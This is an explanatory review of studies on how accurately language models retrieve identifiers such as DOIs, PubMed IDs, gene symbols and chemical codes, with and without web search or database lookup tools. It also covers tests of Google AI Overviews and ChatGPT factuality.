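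A rough calculation suggests that ambiguous names alone would lower scores only slightly. If 13.3% of the names have two KEGG codes each and a model picks one at random, about 7% of its answers would not match the answer key. Mappings between databases could lower scores more, because one record often corresponds to several in another database.

Automatic checks can fail to verify many references that are not fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes an audit of 9,281 references in 50 AI survey papers. The automatic check verified 93.1% of them, and 326 of the rest went through a second check and then manual review. Only 13 of those 326 were fabricated.

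### How errors compound

Small failures at several steps can add up to a low total. As an illustration, suppose that a model finds a page with the right record 70% of the time, picks the right record from it 75% of the time, and gives a code that the key accepts 80% of the time. If each rate applies only when the earlier steps have succeeded, the overall accuracy is

0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.42

These three rates are invented, and nobody has measured them. Their combined result is close to GPT-5's 40.9%, but many other combinations would be too. A model that found the right page 45% of the time and succeeded at the other two steps 97% and 96% of the time would also score 42%. The overall score therefore doesn't show which step is weakest.

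In the illustration, making any single step perfect would still leave many errors. Overall accuracy would rise to 60% with perfect searching, 56% with perfect selection, or 52.5% with perfect copying and scoring. A second search could also help if the model detected that the first had failed. If the second search found the page in 70% of those cases, the search step would succeed 91% of the time and overall accuracy would be about 55%.

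### Whether retrieval alone is enough

Lu and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone is insufficient for this task. Their results support this conclusion for the search set-up they used, but they describe it only as a web search API. They don't name the search engine, or say how many searches a model could make or whether it could open the pages it found.

The other conditions may have hurt the models' performance. If the researchers kept their standard settings, the models searched with thinking off and could write only the code, which gave them little chance to compare candidates or plan a second query. In Pengpun and colleagues' test of entity linking, keyword search raised the overall accuracy of a thinking model but lowered that of a similar model without thinking.

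The paper also doesn't include an experiment that separates the possible causes. The researchers could have given the models the right page, checked whether the search results contained the right code, or accepted every valid code as an answer. Instead they list likely causes, most of which concern memory. They argue that codes are rare in training text, that tokenization splits them into fragments, and that training rewards plausible text over exact text. These may explain the scores without search, but not why a model fails after searching. Ambiguous names and changes to the databases could explain that, but the paper doesn't test either.

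Retrieval can be enough for a model to answer lookup questions even when it remembers almost none of the facts, as long as the records are certain to be in the collection. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system in a Japanese university hospital. On 73 lookup questions, the system scored 1.4% with no documents and 96.3% when software retrieved passages from the hospital's collection. Agents that could search the collection themselves scored between 98.6% and 100%. These questions were different from metabolite mapping and may have been easier.

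In tests of the same system, answering from retrieved passages gave an accuracy of only 16.7% on questions that required filtering or counting, while agents working in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, reached 91.1%. Some of these questions depend on more records than a handful of passages can contain.

Lu and colleagues recommend combining retrieval with software built for the format and rules of each database. That is sensible, but they don't test it. Their results show that an unspecified form of web search was not enough for models from 2025, but they make a broader claim.

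### Newer models on database tasks

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the metabolite test with 2026 models and longer searches. The closest evidence comes from *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026). The researchers asked agents how many viral sequence records met given criteria, and repeated each question three times. Four of the agents were general models that could search the web and run code.

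| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the model that recalled the most codes in *MetaBench*, did worst here. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same kinds of tool and scored 66 points higher, so better models probably account for much of the improvement. This suggests that the 40.9% in *MetaBench* is an outdated estimate of what current models can do.

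Counting records is a different task from finding one identifier, though, and an agent that can run code may query a database directly instead of relying on a search engine. The researchers also found that even the strongest models were too inconsistent to build reliable datasets.

*LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks published in April, showed that leading models still lacked the key ability to use scientific databases reliably. The models also often mishandled long, exact sequences, for which the developers recommend dedicated tools.

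### DOIs and PubMed IDs in medical references

Researchers can also test identifier lookup with references, because a paper can have a DOI and a PubMed ID, its serial number in the PubMed database. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, chose 40 research articles at random from four leading medical journals. They gave each abstract to the free versions of five chatbots and asked for ten related references, each with a DOI, a PubMed ID and a Google Scholar link. They then asked the chatbots to confirm the identifiers and links, and checked all 2,000 references by hand.

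The table gives the share of each chatbot's 400 references with a correct code or link, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Chatbot | DOI | PubMed ID | Google Scholar link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 63% | 37% | 87% |
| ChatGPT | 48% | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 18% | 8% | 44% |
| Perplexity | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Gemini | 13% | 7% | 14% |
| All five | 31% | 19% | 42% |

Of the 2,000 references, 624 had a correct DOI and 372 had a correct PubMed ID. The researchers also checked whether each reference appeared in the original article's reference list. They called a reference a complete miss if it failed every check that applied to it. Overall, 47.8% of references were complete misses, and the rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini.

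A complete miss could still be a real, relevant paper if all its codes were wrong and the original article didn't cite it. The percentages in the table also slightly understate performance, because some references have no PubMed ID to find.

The chatbots got DOIs right more often than PubMed IDs in every case. A PubMed ID is a number, whereas a DOI starts with a publisher's prefix and often includes letters that stand for the journal. DOIs may also appear more often beside paper titles. Every chatbot except Perplexity did better still on Google Scholar links, perhaps because a link can be a search for the title, which requires no identifier.

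The audit can't show how well search works, because Gao and colleagues never say whether the chatbots searched the web. Perplexity probably did, since it is a search service, but it got only 14% of the DOIs right. The paper also lists DeepSeek's model as GPT-4, which is an OpenAI model, so its descriptions of the chatbots may not be reliable. The researchers suggest that asking the chatbots to confirm the codes didn't help, but they recorded only the confirmed answers, so they couldn't compare them with the first ones.

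Grok also did best in an earlier test of eight chatbots, *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025), but DeepSeek came second there, ahead of ChatGPT. Grok got 60% of its references fully correct and DeepSeek 48%. The other six chatbots all fabricated many of theirs.

Newer models with search invent far fewer references. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, to find studies on 20 medical questions (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). The researchers matched 7,676 citations to a study, and 232 of these (3.0%) had an error in details such as the author, year or journal. The error rate was 5.9% for Claude, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Gemini. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, matched no real publication.

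Liu and colleagues' 3.0% and Gao and colleagues' 47.8% measure different things. Liu and colleagues didn't ask for DOIs or PubMed IDs, and they counted a citation with a small mistake as a match. Their models were also newer and used more reasoning. The fall in invented references is probably real, but the study doesn't show that the models can now give correct DOIs or PubMed IDs when asked.

The models also left out many relevant studies. Liu and colleagues compared the models' citations with the studies included in Cochrane systematic reviews of the same questions. On average, a response found 39% of those studies, ranging from 17% for Gemini to 63% for ChatGPT. The odds that a chatbot would find a trial were 50% higher for each doubling of the trial's size. Larger trials may rank higher in search results or appear more often in training text.

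Longer searches don't remove this problem. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents, which search and read for much longer before writing a report. Each had to find 20 references that experts had collected on calcium binding. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no references. But the best agent missed about half of the 20, and GPT-5.5 found 39%.

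Older agents also made up web addresses, which are identifiers too. Rao and colleagues counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this definition, ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses they cited, though a few of these may have been real pages missing from the archive. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep-research agents combined and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But it was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so a longer search doesn't necessarily lead to more invented addresses.

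Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged as invented.

Such a tool confirms only that an address exists, not that it belongs to the source the model meant to cite. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found the same weakness in checks of DOIs. Nine of its 13 fabricated references mixed real and false details, for example by attaching an invented title and authors to a DOI. If the DOI leads to a real paper, checking only that it works makes the false reference look genuine. A reliable check has to compare the title and authors in the DOI's record with those in the reference.

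## Experiments that replace web search with a database lookup

If web search causes many errors on identifiers, replacing it with a better tool should remove them. The main alternative is deterministic lookup, in which software sends an exact key, such as a DOI, to a database and gets back the stored record, with no ranking and no text written by a model. In experiments on scholarly references, genes, chemicals and animal names, database tools removed many errors, but they helped most when the system already had the right key.

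### References written with web search

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for reference entries in BibTeX, a standard format, for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each prompt gave the paper's title and its first author, or both authors if there were two, but no DOI, year or journal. All three models could search the web, and they did so for 97.4% of the entries.

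The researchers scored nine fields per entry: type of publication, author, title, year, journal or conference, volume, issue number, pages and DOI. They accepted values from any version of a paper, preprint or published. Of 23,103 fields, the models got 83.6% right and left out 10.1%. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were made up, and 1.0% came from a different real record.

Only 50.9% of the entries had every field right. Each entry has about eight scorable fields, so if errors were independent, about 23% of entries would be entirely correct. The actual share is higher because errors cluster in the same entries.

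The scoring was lenient on authors and strict on titles. It checked only the first author's surname, which was in the prompt. When the researchers required every author's surname, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. The scoring counted 13.9% of titles as only partly right, mostly because of small formatting differences, and any such title failed the entry.

For DOIs, the models got 75.5% right and left out 16.0%, so about 90% of the DOIs they supplied were correct. Some of the incorrect ones led to a preprint of the right paper. The chatbots in Gao and colleagues' audit got only 31% right, but they were free versions and had to choose the papers themselves.

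Accuracy depended strongly on whether the papers were popular, little-cited or recent. Popular papers were the most cited ones from 2010 to 2022, little-cited papers were in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference by citations, and recent papers appeared in 2025 or 2026.

| Papers | Fields right, GPT-5 | Fields right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fields right, Gemini 3 Flash | Fields right, all three | DOIs right, all three |
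|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| Little-cited | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| Recent | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 52.2% |

The share of entries with no errors also fell, from 60–68% for popular papers to 23–39% for recent ones, depending on the model.

### Wrong papers and wrong fields

Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish two kinds of error. In one, the model describes the wrong paper. They asked GPT-5 for a little-cited 2016 abstract on where cancer returns after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter. It returned a different 2016 paper by the same first author on the same disease, with that paper's journal and DOI. In the other, the model describes the right paper but gets a detail wrong. Gemini gave pages 539–547, a range of the correct length, for a well-known conference paper that is on pages 548–556.

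The researchers infer that a model has described the wrong paper when several fields are wrong together. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. But this pattern has other possible causes. Missing fields count as wrong, so a model that returns a bare entry gets several fields wrong at once. A model that describes the preprint of a published paper can also get the venue, DOI and page numbers wrong together.

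A direct count suggests that entries rarely describe the wrong paper entirely. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and 14 had three or more fields taken from another record. The remaining 463 had three or more errors of mixed kinds, and some of these could also describe the wrong paper.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend checking the author, venue and year to catch a wrong paper. In the GPT-5 example, only the venue would have shown that the paper was wrong, and a second paper by the same author in the same journal and year would pass all three checks. Comparing the title with the one the user asked for is simpler.

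### Whether the decline shows reliance on memory

Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the 27.7-point drop from popular to recent papers as evidence that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. This is plausible because models have seen the details of popular papers many times in training. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, 48 of them on popular papers, and got 85.1% of the fields right. But GPT-5 chose which searches to skip, so this figure doesn't show how well it would do from memory on popular papers in general.

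The study has no closed-book run, so its results can't be used to separate what the models remembered from what they found. Popular papers are also easier to find, because more web pages mention them and many of those pages include a reference that can be copied. Search engines may not have indexed the newest papers at all.

Some of the study's own results point to search as the cause. GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, so it had no memory of papers from 2025 or 2026. Yet its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this 25-point drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers. It is nearly as large as the overall drop they attribute to memory.

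Better search also explains the differences between models more easily than better memory does. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 9.7 points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.7 points lower, even though Gemini has the earlier knowledge cutoff (January 2025 against August 2025). Gemini's smaller drop doesn't seem to come from searching more, since it consulted a median of only 8 sources per entry, while GPT-5 consulted 50.

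Rao and Callison-Burch also say that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. Gemini's page numbers look like this kind of error. But the companies' search tools don't show how a model used the pages it found, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell copied fields from remembered ones. Running the same 931 prompts without search would give a fix rate and a break rate for each group of papers. Giving the models the right page would show how often they fail to copy from it.

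### A lookup tool that the model can call

Rao and Callison-Burch then tested a remedy, a small program called clibib. Given a DOI, a PubMed ID or an ISBN, clibib queries the Zotero Translation Server, part of a free reference manager, and gets back the one record that the publisher or a database has stored under that code. Given only a title, clibib searches for candidates, ranks them by how many words their titles share with the query, and takes the best match, so this route isn't deterministic.

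In the first set-up, the model could call clibib while it was answering. It was instructed to search the web for the paper's DOI or address, pass that to clibib and return the result. Only GPT-5 and Claude were tested, because Google's interface did not allow its search tool and a custom tool in the same request. The two models used clibib for 98.5% of the entries, and the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%. They corrected 43.4% of the fields that had been wrong and introduced errors into 4.8% of those that had been right.

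The gain in fully correct entries was much larger. GPT-5's share rose by 23 points to 69.2%, and Claude's rose by 17 points to 70.4%. Many entries had only one or two errors, often a missing issue number, and a database record easily corrects those.

The tool helped much less when the model had found the wrong paper, because the model would then look up the wrong DOI. It corrected 49.2% of missing fields but only 14.9% of fields taken from another record. On recent papers, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.4%, which cut the number of wrong fields by only about a tenth, compared with more than a third on little-cited papers. This was despite 85.3% of lookups for recent papers returning a record. The models may have looked up the wrong paper, ignored the record or received an incomplete one.

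### A separate revision step

In the second set-up, the model first wrote its entry with web search alone. Software then looked up the paper with clibib and gave the model both versions. At this stage the model had no tools and was instructed to use the database's values if the two titles matched and to keep its own entry otherwise.

| Fields right | Web search only | Model calls clibib | Separate revision step |
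|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |
| All three | 83.6% | not tested | 91.5% |

Fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision step corrected 52.3% of the wrong fields and introduced errors into 0.8% of the correct ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating the search from the revision produces larger gains and fewer new errors, regardless of the model used.

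Another difference between the two set-ups weakens this conclusion. In the first, the model had to find the DOI itself. In the second, according to the published algorithm, the software took the address, DOI or title, in that order, from the "paper metadata". The algorithm lists this metadata separately from the model's own entry, so it appears to be the benchmark's record of the paper. About 95% of the 931 papers have a DOI in that record. The software therefore almost certainly started with the correct key, which is the hardest thing to find and one of the nine fields the models had to supply.

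The results fit this reading. The revision step corrected 57.1% of the fields that GPT-5 had taken from another record, compared with 15.1% when GPT-5 called the tool itself. If the software had used the DOI in GPT-5's own answer, it would have looked up the same wrong paper and could hardly have corrected so many. But the description isn't precise enough to be certain. The printed algorithm compares the returned title with the query, which makes no sense when the query is a DOI, so the program the researchers ran must have differed from it in at least that respect.

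If the software did use the benchmark's key, 91.5% measures how well models merge an official record into a draft when the system already knows which paper it needs. A user with only a title doesn't have that key. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly note that other systems can reach near-perfect accuracy from a known DOI, but people usually describe papers in words. A fairer test would look up the record using the DOI in the model's first answer or the title in the prompt, and compare the result with the first set-up.

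The benchmark's answers also came partly from clibib, which could have inflated the gains. To check this, the researchers compared gains across fields. The gain was 9.8 points in the three fields of science where they had compared the answers with a second database, and 2.8 points in materials science, where they had no second source. They argue that inflated gains would show the opposite pattern, and they suggest that materials science gained little because the databases cover its journals poorly.

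That explanation conflicts with the paper's figures from the first set-up, where 93.4% of lookups in materials science succeeded, more than in AI (81.8%) or medicine (87.5%). The second database also covered only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers first sampled. The records are probably right in most cases because publishers supplied them, but clibib would have an advantage where two official sources format a title or a page range differently.

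### Letting software copy the record

With access to database records, Claude filled in only 32.2% of the fields it had left out. Some lookups returned nothing, but a model can also drop parts of a record when rewriting it. Szeider (2026) measured this loss in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* by removing the model from the last step.

Szeider took 104 papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and rewrote them as the kind of vague citation authors put in drafts, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to produce the full entries using one of three methods. Some had only web search. Others searched DBLP and wrote the entries themselves. The rest searched DBLP and passed the key of the chosen record to a program, which saved the entry to a file without showing it to the model. The table gives averages over three runs.

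| Result | Web search | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, program exports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Searching the DBLP database instead of the web raised the share of perfect entries by 19 points, and letting the program copy the record added another 36. The models that searched DBLP never wrote a false detail, but they omitted details, often the DOI, volume or pages. Szeider lists DOIs among the data that the search returned but doesn't mention volumes or pages, so the models may not have seen some of the omitted details.

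With web search, the model sometimes substituted plausible but false details. For example, it changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and invented page numbers when it couldn't find them.

The share of wrong papers stayed between 15% and 19% in all three conditions. Szeider attributes these errors to the citations, because a description like "Chaki ieee25" fits several papers and no tool can determine which one the author meant. In real use, a model could ask the user. The database still helped a little with this problem. Web search returned far fewer entries, and 27% of them were for the wrong paper, compared with about 16% for DBLP.

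Every paper in this test was guaranteed to be in DBLP, which also supplied the answer key, so the system would probably score below 82.7% on an ordinary reference list. The comparison between the two DBLP conditions is more reliable because both had the same advantage.

### Gene names and codes

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on biological identifiers three years earlier. In *GeneGPT*, they connected Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). They showed the model examples of web addresses that query the databases. When it wrote an address followed by an arrow, a program paused it, fetched the result, added it to the text and let the model continue.

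To answer "What is the official gene symbol of LMP10?", the system searches the gene database, which returns three record numbers. It then fetches those records, which include the mouse gene Psmb10 and the human gene PSMB10, and has to pick the human one.

The questions came from GeneTuring, a set of genomics tests that had 50 questions per task at the time. The table compares the better version of GeneGPT with two systems from early 2023. A variant here is a single-letter difference in DNA, and its code is an identifier that doesn't describe the variant.

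| Task | ChatGPT, from memory | New Bing, with web search | GeneGPT, with NCBI databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias to official gene symbol | 7% | 66% | 84% |
| Ensembl code to gene symbol | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Variant code to gene | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Variant code to chromosome | 5% | 1% | 98% |
| Disease to related genes | 31% | 84% | 66% |

Web search did well on gene names but almost never found the answer for a variant. Jin and colleagues explain that search engines usually don't index specialised databases, which may also explain the low scores with search in *MetaBench*. On diseases, web search beat the database, probably because many ordinary pages discuss the genes behind a disease.

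The three systems used different models, so the tool isn't the only difference between the columns. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) came closer to a paired test by running GPT-4o in three ways: from memory, with web access through ChatGPT, and with SeqSnap, a tool the researchers built to query NCBI's databases. They expanded GeneTuring to 100 questions per task, asked each question three times and graded the answers by hand.

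GPT-4o's accuracy at converting Ensembl codes to gene symbols rose from 1% from memory to 99% with web access, by far the largest gain from web search on any identifier task in these studies. Many public pages list a gene's Ensembl code beside its symbol, so a search for the exact code finds the answer directly. Web access also substantially reduced errors on gene aliases, and GPT-4o with web access outperformed the other nine systems on that task, including SeqSnap.

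On variants, by contrast, GPT-4o got nearly every location wrong both from memory and with web access, while SeqSnap answered every question correctly. Shang and colleagues suggest that many variants are rare and appear on few public web pages. So whether web search is enough depends on whether ordinary pages print the code beside the name.

SeqSnap did badly on converting Ensembl codes, although GeneGPT's perfect score shows that the answers were available in NCBI's databases. SeqSnap's developers probably had not provided for this kind of question. The system sorts each question into a category and then calls a matching service, and the services that Shang and colleagues describe cover DNA sequences and variants but not gene names.

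### When a lookup by name is also a search

GeneGPT got eight of the 50 alias questions wrong. In two cases it misread the result, and in the other six it made the right query but the records returned didn't contain the answer. A gene's code leads to one record, but an alias can match several genes in that database, or none.

Two groups have since rebuilt the system because OpenAI withdrew the Codex models it depended on. In *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and got 68% on aliases with one version and 76% with another. Most of the better version's errors on the benchmark came from answers missing from NCBI or from long database responses that made the model lose track of the question. They then built a system that also searches HGNC's database of gene names and the UCSC genome database. It averaged 98% on aliases and Ensembl codes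 together, so it must have got at least about 96% of the aliases right.

The extra databases are a likely reason for the improvement, but Abedini and colleagues changed several things at once and acknowledge that they can't tell which change produced it.

The other study, *Beyond GeneGPT* (Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2025), used open models and described two failures in detail. In one, Qwen2.5 was asked for the official symbol of "GalNAc-T4" and answered GALNT4. The answer key had POC1B-GALNT4, a different gene, because the database lists "GalNAc-T4" as an alias of that gene and "GALNAC-T4" as an alias of GALNT4. The two aliases differ only in capitalization, and a biologist might well accept the model's answer.

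In the other case, the model had to find which chromosome the gene RGS16 is on and left out a setting that sorts results by relevance. The query returned only the first five or ten records, so the right one could be missing. Querying a database by name therefore has some of the same weaknesses as web search, including ambiguous names and poor ranking.

### When databases disagree

Chemical databases often give different structures for the same name or code, even when no language model is involved. In *How to crack a SMILES*, Müller (2025) describes several causes. Some services confuse a salt with its parent compound, and others misread the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms from a poor drawing. The same CAS number, the registry code chemists use most, can lead to different forms of a substance in different databases.

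Müller's program, MoleculeResolver, queries up to nine services for each name or CAS number and converts the results to a standard form for comparison. It chooses the structure returned by the most services. If there is no clear winner and the candidates differ only in three-dimensional detail, it takes the more detailed one. If that fails and the query was a name, it gives priority to the structure from OPSIN, a program that works out structures from the rules of chemical naming. As a last resort, it takes the first candidate in alphabetical order and can issue a warning.

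On all four of Müller's test sets, combining the services gave a better balance of precision (the share of returned structures that are correct) and recall (the share of expected structures found) than any single service. Requiring more services to agree raised precision but lowered recall, because fewer compounds met the condition. CAS numbers worked better than names. They contain a check digit, so software can detect most typing errors, while a name can vary in spelling and still look valid.

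Agreement between services is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share data. Müller notes that PubChem, the US government's CompTox database and CAS Common Chemistry exchange names and CAS numbers. If two services are each wrong on 5% of compounds and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. If one copied its records from the other, both are wrong on the same 5%, and they always agree.

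### When the database has no match

Old names are a harder test because the database may not contain them. Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026), in *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna*, extracted animal names from official descriptions of the districts of Württemberg, a kingdom in southern Germany. They then matched each name to its identifier in GBIF, an international database of species. The texts use old spellings, abbreviated Latin names, and German names that have fallen out of use.

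The researchers searched a local copy of the data because GBIF's own search for common names matches any text in its records. For example, a query for "Bär", the German word for "bear", could return species described by a botanist named Johannes Bär.

A domain expert checked 300 names and couldn't settle 27 (9%), which the researchers left out of the accuracy figures. The database lookup returned an answer for 61% of names, and 92% of those answers were right. The researchers then gave the unmatched names and the original text to a language model, asked it for the modern scientific name, and looked that up. With Llama 3.1, the best of three models, every name got an answer, and accuracy was 83%.

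Accuracy fell from 92% to 83% because the first figure covers only the names that the lookup answered, while the second covers all the names. The lookup alone gave a right answer for about 56% of all the names, a wrong one for 5% and none for 39%. Adding the model raised the right answers to 83% and the wrong ones to 17%, so the model was right on roughly 69% of the names that the database couldn't match. A researcher who needs a complete list would want the model's answers, but one who needs a reliable list would leave those names blank.

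Many of the wrong answers were near misses, such as the greylag goose instead of the bean goose. Accuracy was 87% for birds but 48% for insects, though the test included only 23 insects. In this design, the database returns the code for the name the model supplies, which suits models that produce names far more accurately than codes.

### Asking for the code and its label together

When a model writes a code itself, software can check it against the database afterwards. Checking only that the code exists misses most errors, since most wrong codes are real codes for something else. ai4curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, a guide for people who maintain scientific databases, recommends asking the model for both the code and its official label and checking that the two match.

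For example, GO:0005515 is the code for "protein binding". If a model gives that code with the label "DNA binding", a check that the code exists will miss the error, but comparing the labels will catch it. The same comparison works for a paper's PubMed ID and title, a gene's HGNC number and symbol, or a compound's ChEBI code and name. It would have caught the wrong code for D-glucose in *MetaBench*.

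The check needs software that can query an official source. The guide suggests public services such as the Ontology Lookup Service for biomedical vocabularies. The check works less well where no such service exists or where the data change quickly. The guide says the approach works well in practice but gives no measurements.

A label and code that match each other can still be the wrong answer. When GPT-5 described the wrong paper in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, its title and DOI came from the same real record, so they would have passed a matching check. The software also has to compare the label with what the user asked for. In that example, the two titles share at most a quarter of their distinct words, below the 30% that Rao and Callison-Burch required before accepting a database record. An exact comparison would be too strict, because it would reject a correct code if the model used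 a synonym.

A model that can see the result of the check might also change the label to fit a wrong code. To prevent this, the software could let the model change only the code. Or the model could supply only the label and the software could look up the code, as in the study of animal names. Someone would then need to review only the names that match several records or none.

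## Evidence from search products and published papers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the model and the tools it could use. People who look up facts usually rely on finished products, whose makers choose the model, the search engine and the instructions, and can change them without notice. Tests of these products, and of papers written with their help, can show how often errors reach readers. They provide little evidence of how much search helps, because they rarely repeat the same questions without search.

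### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. The AI startup Oumi tested them for The New York Times by asking Google the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. In between, Google upgraded the model that handled the most complex questions from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times's April article, gives the figures in the first two rows of the table, and the last row is derived from them.

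| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

Some of the errors came from poor sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Google linked to a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In other cases Google found a good page and still got the answer wrong. For example, it linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but said there was no record of his induction.

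Google's spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. SimpleQA does contain incorrect answers, but they account for only part of Google's errors. Even if all of the 2.8% of answers that Wei and colleagues found faulty had counted against Google, correcting them would raise its accuracy only from 91% to about 94%. Oumi adds that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. Faulty answers also can't explain the improvement between the two rounds, because Oumi used the same questions in both.

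The second objection is stronger. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, nevertheless applies the 9% error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year, assumes that half of them produce an overview, and estimates 616 million wrong answers a day. That estimate depends on an error rate from deliberately hard questions and a guess about how often overviews appear. Hard questions are still the relevant ones for judging how well models answer questions about rare facts.

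SimpleQA also leaves out some questions on which AI Overviews may do worse. Its answers don't change over time, so it doesn't measure errors about recent events. When a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview said there were no credible reports of his death, even though a news article about his death appeared directly below. SimpleQA also doesn't include pages written to mislead. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up, and a day later Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating.

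Oumi didn't test the model without search. The closest substitute is Google's finding that Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time. If that figure came from the same model and comparable questions, search removed about two-thirds of the errors. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that AI Overviews probably ran on a smaller, less capable version of Gemini 3, in which case the gain from search could be larger. The article also points out that Oumi's study doesn't compare the overviews with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether people would have done better by opening the pages themselves.

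### What "fully supported" means

Oumi calls an overview trustworthy if it is correct and fully supported, and says 39% of Gemini 3's overviews meet that standard. An overview could fall short by being incorrect or only partly supported, so the figure doesn't show that most of Google's links don't support its answers.

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but it judged support on every claim in the overview. An overview with the right date, a page confirming it and one unsupported aside counts as ungrounded. The sources supported 67% of claims. If each claim independently had that chance of being supported, 45% of overviews with two claims would be fully supported, but only about 14% of those with five. A model that writes longer overviews would therefore do worse even if its sources were just as good. Oumi doesn't report the length of the overviews, so some of the rise in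 the ungrounded share from 37% to 56% could come from longer answers.

The check also covered only part of each linked page. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the overview with that passage, the page's title and its address. It left out overviews with any other kind of link. A sentence elsewhere on the page could have supported a claim that Oumi counted as unsupported. Google doesn't disclose what text its model receives, so Oumi had to assume it was the passage, title and address.

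Oumi used GPT-5 to grade whether answers were correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources supported them. Oumi checked a small sample by hand and reports that on 25 correct overviews, HallOumi++ had a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of about 3%. Since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one, these rates probably refer to individual claims. Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it offers a platform for building such checkers.

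The decline in support still matters. Oumi compared the two rounds on questions that had usable overviews and links both times, under the same strict rules. People who want to check an answer usually look at the linked passage first, and in February that passage was less likely to cover everything in the summary.

### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI can test its products on realistic questions because it has its users' conversations. For the GPT-5 system card, it ran four models with browsing enabled on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. A grading model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. The results are in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

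| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
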